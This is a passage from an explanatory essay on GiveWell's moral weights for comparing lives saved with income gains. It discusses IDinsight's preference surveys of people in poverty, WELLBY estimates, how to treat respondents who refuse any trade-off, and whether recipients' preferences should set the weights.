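- The "Bayesian truth serum" asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of everyone else's. It rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted.

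None of this made the answers more consistent than in 2019, and people's offers for medicine were no closer to being proportional to the cut in risk. As in 2019, about a quarter of the Kenyan respondents never switched to the cash.

IDinsight thinks the similar results make the 2019 methods more credible, and they do suggest that the 2019 answers were not a fluke of one set of interviews. But the results would also be similar if both surveys had the same bias. The pilots also tested several techniques with about 100 people in each country, so they could easily have missed a modest improvement.

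The results for anaemia and family planning cast more doubt on the choice experiments. Many respondents would not name a number of cash transfers that they would prefer to reducing anaemia in children. Nearly everyone refused to choose cash over access to family planning for a young woman who was not yet pregnant. A belief that life has no price could explain why someone never trades a child's life for money, but it does not explain these refusals. Distrust of cash might explain them, as it did for some never-switchers in 2019, and so might an objection to choosing between a health service and money.

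IDinsight recommended returning to the 2019 willingness-to-pay questions, a method economists call contingent valuation, for comparing lives with consumption. It also preferred this method for the new outcomes, although respondents tended to name market prices they knew. For family planning, the method worked better when interviewers first guided respondents through imagining the situation. IDinsight suggested that future studies also let groups discuss the questions before answering.

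If GiveWell relied on the 2019 willingness-to-pay answers alone, its weights would be 143 for a young child and 118 for an older person. For deaths from malaria, the current weight would rise by about 25 percent for a young child and about 60 percent for an older person.

### The weights now in force

GiveWell has not made that change. Its current weights, on a page it last updated in July 2025, still come from the 2020 formula:

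| Outcome | Weight |
|---|---|
| Doubling one person's consumption for a year | 1 |
| Averting a year lived with disability | 2.3 |
| Averting the death of a newborn | 84 |
| Averting a death at ages 1 to 4 | 127 |
| Averting a death at ages 5 to 9 | 134 |
| Averting a death at age 40 | 86 |
| Averting a death over age 80 | 12 |
| Averting a malaria death under age 5 (average) | 116 |
| Averting a malaria death at age 5 or over (average) | 73 |

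A year lived with disability is equivalent to a full year of healthy life lost to illness or disability, so a year with a milder condition counts for only a fraction of the 2.3.

After the pilots, IDinsight understood that GiveWell was preparing to ask about these preferences in upcoming surveys. But GiveWell's *How We're Searching for the Best Ways to Help in 2026* (2026), which sets out each research team's priorities, includes neither a new preference survey nor a revision of the weights.

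In the May 2026 GiveWell podcast *Expanding Our Search for Cost-Effective Ways to Reduce Poverty*, chief executive Elie Hassenfeld said that moral weights still play a major role in choosing between health and income programmes. He described them as answers to philosophical questions on which GiveWell has no special expertise.

In 2025, however, GiveWell made an exception to its standard weights, setting aside up to $10 million for the first year of an expanded livelihoods programme. It judges these grants from the perspective of a donor who values income gains twice as much as the standard weights do, because some donors, staff and people affected by its programmes hold that view. For these grants, averting a young child's death from malaria in effect counts as much as 58 years of doubled consumption, which is closer to the staff's old figure of 47 than to either of the survey's figures.

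## Whether recipients' preferences should set the weights

GiveWell treats the preferences of people in poverty as one input among several. Someone could hold instead that these preferences should set the weights outright, and argue for it like this:

1. Moral weights should reflect what is good for the people whom the programmes affect.
2. Those people's preferences determine what is good for them, or are the best evidence of it.
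3. An allocator can combine differing preferences into one number.
4. Therefore the allocator should use that number as the weight.

Even if this is right, it doesn't lead straight to IDinsight's figures, because IDinsight did not pick its respondents from among the charities' recipients. GiveWell also has doubts about the argument itself. In 2019 GiveWell wrote that how far to defer might depend on whether:

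- well-being is about satisfied preferences or autonomy, or about something more objective
- one agrees with the moral reasons that respondents gave
- respondents know the relevant facts better than other decision-makers do, such as how much more money improves a life.

### Someone's values decide anyway

The simplest argument for deferring to recipients is that no alternative is neutral. Before 2019 the weights came from GiveWell's staff, who relied on studies of people in rich countries, and donors now supply 60 percent of the age weights. GiveWell conceded in its 2020 account of the weights that its staff have no unique ability to make these judgements. It wrote that the people it tries to help "have the most insight into what would actually be most helpful to them".

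One organisation's values can also influence another's. According to The Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research, the large funder Coefficient Giving values a lost year of healthy life at $100,000, a figure based partly on preference studies and VSL research and partly on GiveWell's values.

IDinsight argues for using recipients' preferences on the grounds that whoever sets the priorities for GiveWell's money has power over the people it is meant to help. GiveWell directed $397 million to health and development programmes in 2024. IDinsight thinks that asking recipients what they prefer might make GiveWell one of the most democratic private foundations in the world. When IDinsight released the 2019 results, its co-founder Neil Buddy Shah also made a moral case for using evidence, because it can give the people affected by anti-poverty programmes more of a voice.

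The survey was closer to a consultation than a democratic process, because respondents did not choose which outcomes to compare or how much their answers would count, and they can't remove the people who decide. But this is an objection to how little GiveWell deferred to them, so it is hardly a reason against deferring more. IDinsight itself wants funders to ask such questions regularly and in more places, instead of relying on a single survey.

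A better objection is that other people also have a claim to a say in the weights. Donors provide the money, and GiveWell wants its weights to be broadly what donors would expect, or else to explain the difference. Since someone's values must decide, respondents deserve a say at least as much as staff and donors do, but it doesn't follow that respondents should have the only say.

### Preferences and well-being

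Economists have a standard reason for letting recipients' preferences set the weights. Redfern and colleagues explain that benefit-cost analysis assumes each person is the best judge of their own welfare, a principle called consumer sovereignty. If that is right, the amount people would pay for a lower risk of death shows how much it is worth to them.

Relying on the VSL alone then requires two more assumptions: that the only goal is to satisfy individuals' preferences about their own lives, and that the survey measured those preferences correctly. Redfern and colleagues doubt both. They also asked people to choose as decision-makers, because public decisions involve fairness, custom and who gets what. An allocator can start from the VSL and adjust it for fairness, use the answers people gave as decision-makers, or mix the two. No single economic theory justifies the mixture, and IDinsight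 let GiveWell's staff choose how much each method should count, so the weights still depended partly on staff judgement even where the aim was to follow respondents.

People also sometimes prefer what is worse for them. They may choose a small benefit now over a much larger one later, or fear death so much that they would give up almost any comfort to live a little longer. Plant, McGuire and Donaldson (2020), in *Using Subjective Well-Being to Estimate the Moral Weights of Averting Deaths*, point out that stated preferences rely on predictions of how imagined events would feel. Psychologists have found that people predict this badly, partly because they give too much weight to whatever is easy to picture.

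But staff and donors have to make the same predictions, and they know far less than the respondents about what it is like to live on less than a dollar a day. Some people who have always been poor may learn to expect little, and so undervalue what money could do for them, but the respondents' low life satisfaction scores don't suggest that they had come to find poverty acceptable.

Plant and colleagues, who wrote for the Happier Lives Institute, a research group, show how an allocator could use measured life satisfaction instead. Their unit, the WELLBY, is one extra point on a life-satisfaction scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. To value consumption, they used trials of GiveDirectly's transfers in Kenya. They estimated that life satisfaction first rises by 0.26 standard deviations and that the gain then shrinks by 32 percent a year. To value a child's life, they calculated

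WELLBYs lost = (expected life satisfaction − neutral point) × years of life lost.

The neutral point is the life satisfaction score at which living on is neither good nor bad for a person. Suppose a child dies at 4 but could otherwise have expected to live to 66 with a life satisfaction of 4. If the neutral point is 2, the child loses (4 − 2) × 62 = 124 WELLBYs.

Using their full set of inputs and counting the family's grief, Plant and colleagues estimated that averting a young child's death was worth 154 years of doubled consumption, close to the 143 from willingness to pay. The figure fell to 33 when they switched to the time-relative interest account, a different theory of why death is bad. On that theory, a death matters less if the person has only a weak psychological connection to their future self, as a small child does. Plant and colleagues did not choose between the theories, and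 they offered the estimate as a demonstration of the method rather than as a new set of weights.

An advantage of their method is that people report how their lives are going instead of guessing. But nobody can rate being dead from experience, so the value of a life depends heavily on the neutral point. A small British survey put it at about 2, and an equally small test by IDinsight put it at 0.56. At a life satisfaction of 2.3, the lowest that Plant and colleagues considered, a year of life is worth 0.3 WELLBYs using the British figure and 1.74 using IDinsight's, nearly six times as much. Both surveys found the neutral point by asking people about life and death, so the method still depends on stated preferences at the step where they matter most.

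### Weights for each person, each community or everyone

An allocator who accepts that preferences should count must still decide whose preferences apply to which outcomes. The most direct approach is to judge each effect by the preferences of the person it falls on. If one villager cares more about income and her neighbour more about survival, the allocator uses different weights for each. This fits the idea that people's preferences determine what is good for them.

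Recipients' preferences can't directly set the weights for children under five, who have no considered preferences about income and death. These children account for most of the lives that malaria nets save. IDinsight used adults' answers as stand-ins. Parents probably know and care about their child more than anyone else does, so what they would pay to protect the child is a reasonable substitute, but it is still the parent's preference.

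Following each person's preferences also seems to make rich lives count for more, since richer people can pay more for safety. In dollars, the US VSL of $9.7 million is 287 times the survey's $33,798 for people aged 5 and over. GiveWell's unit removes most of this difference, because it compares a life with a doubling of the same person's consumption:

- United States: $9.7 million / $53,107 ≈ 183
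- Survey: $33,798 / $286 ≈ 118.

An American life then counts for about one and a half times as much. Few people would defend even that gap, but the choice of unit has shrunk it far more than any change in whose preferences count.

The allocator could instead use one set of weights for each community, based on its members' average view. This covers young children, but it is hard to see why the opinion of a neighbour the child may not even know should determine how bad death is for the child. There are two possible replies, though neither makes the neighbours' opinion decisive. The community also suffers from the death, because it grieves and loses someone who would have helped to support others, and its members can speak for that harm. They may also know better than outsiders what sort of life the child could expect.

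Using community weights could also mean funding different programmes in different places. Suppose again that one programme averts two young children's deaths and another doubles consumption for 150 people for a year. In the choice experiment, respondents valued a child's life at $14,499 in Kenya and $200,877 in Ghana, which convert to weights of about 51 and 702. Two deaths averted would count for about 101 in Kenya, less than the 150 for consumption, and about 1,400 in Ghana. An allocator would therefore fund the consumption programme in Kenya and the life-saving programme in Ghana. The country figures are too imprecise to guide allocation yet, but if the difference were real, an allocator who used community weights would have to accept funding different programmes in the two countries.

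GiveWell uses the same weights everywhere, which is practical because it compares charities that work in many countries. The philosophical justification is less clear. If there are correct weights independent of what people prefer, preferences could be evidence of what they are. But then it matters how good people's judgement is, and the views of donors and philosophers could be evidence too. If the right weights depend on what people prefer, it is odd to average everyone's preferences instead of using each person's or each community's own. Using the same weights everywhere works best as a compromise, because GiveWell needs one set and it would be wrong to leave out the people those weights affect most.

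### Averaging in people who accept no trade-off

A single respondent can make an average useless. Suppose 999 people value a child's life at $30,000 and one person says that no amount of money is enough. The average is about $40,000 if that person's answer is counted as $10 million, and about $1 million if it is counted as $1 billion. If the answer is taken literally, the average is infinite.

In the survey, 38 percent of respondents refused every amount up to $10 million. GiveWell describes the treatment of these never-switchers as "very impactful" for its weights. The answers can produce almost any value:

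| Way of combining the answers | Value of a child's life | Moral weight |
|---|---|---|
| IDinsight's logit model | $91,000 | 318 |
| Average, with never-switchers at $10 million | at least $3.8 million | at least 13,300 |
| Average of lives per dollar, turned back into dollars per life | at most $12,500 | at most 44 |
| Median in Ghana | about $10 million or more | about 35,000 or more |
| Median of those who switched | about $30,000 | about 105 |

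The third row shows how much the result depends on the unit. In a 2019 talk, Redfern said that interviewers pushed people who always chose cash down to a choice between one life and a single $1,000 transfer. About 8 percent still chose the cash. If the allocator averages lives per dollar instead of dollars per life, never-switchers count as zero and these 8 percent largely determine the result. That makes $1,000 worth at least 0.08 lives on average, so a life is worth at most $12,500. The same answers therefore give a value less than a three-hundredth of the figure in the row above.

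The median is less sensitive to extreme answers, but only when a minority of people give them. In Ghana, 52 percent never switched, so the median has no upper limit. If another 3 in 100 Ghanaians had switched, it would have been finite. It seems arbitrary for the answer to depend on so few people.

A cap avoids an infinite value, but someone has to choose the cap. IDinsight's model in effect capped never-switchers at about 100 transfers, and Redfern said that fully including their views would have made the value about 50 times as high. An allocator who knew the right cap would already know a good deal about the right weight, and would have less reason to survey recipients. A defender could answer that the exact cap often does not matter, since any weight above 75 favours saving the two children in the example above. That is a good reason to use a cap for a particular decision, but the capped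 value still does not measure what respondents think a life is worth.

Another option is to infer people's values from what they do. Even never-switchers presumably spend money on things other than safety, so they don't act as though survival had unlimited value. But people's choices reveal their values only if they know the risks. Li cites a study of petrochemical workers in Taiwan who thought their jobs were about 35 percent deadlier than official figures showed. Purchases also involve people's own money, while the never-switchers were saying how the community's money should be used.

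Leaving out the never-switchers gives a value of about $30,000. Redfern called this very similar to GiveWell's existing weights, although it is about twice the $14,000 that the staff's weight for a young child implied. Leaving out the never-switchers also means ignoring more than a third of respondents only because of what they think.

The allocator could also divide the budget instead of averaging the values. If the shares matched the survey answers, about 38 percent of the money would go to saving lives regardless of what else it could buy, and the rest would follow the other respondents' views. GiveWell considered something similar in 2020, when it suggested setting money aside for grants that look good under "other reasonable moral weights". Its 2025 livelihoods grants do this for people who value income more. Dividing the budget respects absolute views without applying them to the whole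 budget, but the allocator must still decide which views are reasonable enough to get a share.

### Using a number from people who reject the comparison

Many respondents were refusing to compare life with money, rather than placing a very high value on life. IDinsight reached the same conclusion from the 2025 pilots, though it could not tell whether people held a deep moral conviction or simply would not engage with the question. Redfern described such views as deontological, meaning they rest on duties or rules rather than on adding up good outcomes.

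Some philosophers also reject adding up benefits across people. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has examined charitable giving under contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if one cannot justify it to others. Many contractualists compare people's complaints one at a time. A child who will die has a stronger complaint than any one family that misses out on $1,000, and on this view the number of families may not matter. The never-switchers did not necessarily hold this theory, but it shows that their answer need not come from confusion.

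An allocator who turns such a refusal into a value of about $100,000 is no longer deferring to the person who refused. An allocator who took the refusal literally would fund no cash transfers as long as the money could save one more life anywhere, whatever the cost. GiveWell is right that these answers are "not helpful for resource allocation", but they could still be correct.

The question about cash described lives that the programme would certainly save, and Redfern and colleagues suspect that this certainty made people more likely to choose the extra life over the cash. A bed net only lowers a child's risk of dying, and when the survey asked about risks, even respondents who would never trade a child's life for cash named a finite price for reducing them. An allocator may therefore be able to use the willingness-to-pay figures without claiming that these people had put a price on a life.

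Small cuts in risk add up, so distributing enough nets will almost certainly save some children, even though nobody can say which ones. IDinsight did not ask respondents whether they saw nets as buying lower risk or as rescuing children, and which of their responses to follow depends on the answer. Discussing such questions in groups, as IDinsight proposes, could help because the groups could consider both descriptions of the same programme.

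An allocator may also disagree with respondents' morals. After Redfern's talk, an audience member asked what IDinsight would do if people said that men's lives mattered more than women's. Redfern answered that there has to be a limit to deference, and that simply defaulting to the results "leads us to some dangerous places". An allocator could reject that sexist view because it denies that everyone affected counts equally. Someone who thinks life is sacred and beyond price doesn't deny this, so an allocator would need a different reason to overrule them.

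### Giving cash instead

If people know best what is good for them, an allocator could skip the weights and give them the money. Recipients could buy nets, food or fertiliser based on their own preferences and what they know about local prices. Li calls cash transfers a great service but argues that respecting preferences can take more than cash. People may value survival highly and still not buy protection, because they put it off or local shops don't sell it. They may also buy too little of a product when part of the benefit goes to their neighbours. In these cases, giving away nets can satisfy recipients' preferences better than an equal amount of cash.

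This reply needs evidence, because it lets an outsider overrule what people buy by appealing to what they really want. It is easiest to show that a product is unavailable, because an allocator can check the shops. It is harder to tell whether someone who doesn't buy a net is putting it off or has decided that other things matter more.

The survey makes it less obvious that giving cash is the respectful choice. When asked to choose for their community, many respondents preferred saving lives to handing out money. A funder who distributes malaria nets instead of cash follows that preference but leaves each household with less choice. Respect for autonomy is therefore a reason for either option, and it doesn't determine how much good each one does.

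Respondents' knowledge also leaves the question open. They know better than GiveWell what extra income would do for a family, and GiveWell (2020) thinks this knowledge probably matters more for comparing income with health than for comparing deaths at different ages. But GiveWell has trial results on how many deaths bed nets prevent, which few villagers have seen. It makes sense to use respondents' views to decide how much outcomes matter, and trial results to judge which programmes produce them.

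Cash also leaves the decision to the adult who receives it. A child under five has no say in whether the household buys a bed net, so an allocator who gives cash is still making a choice about the child's survival.
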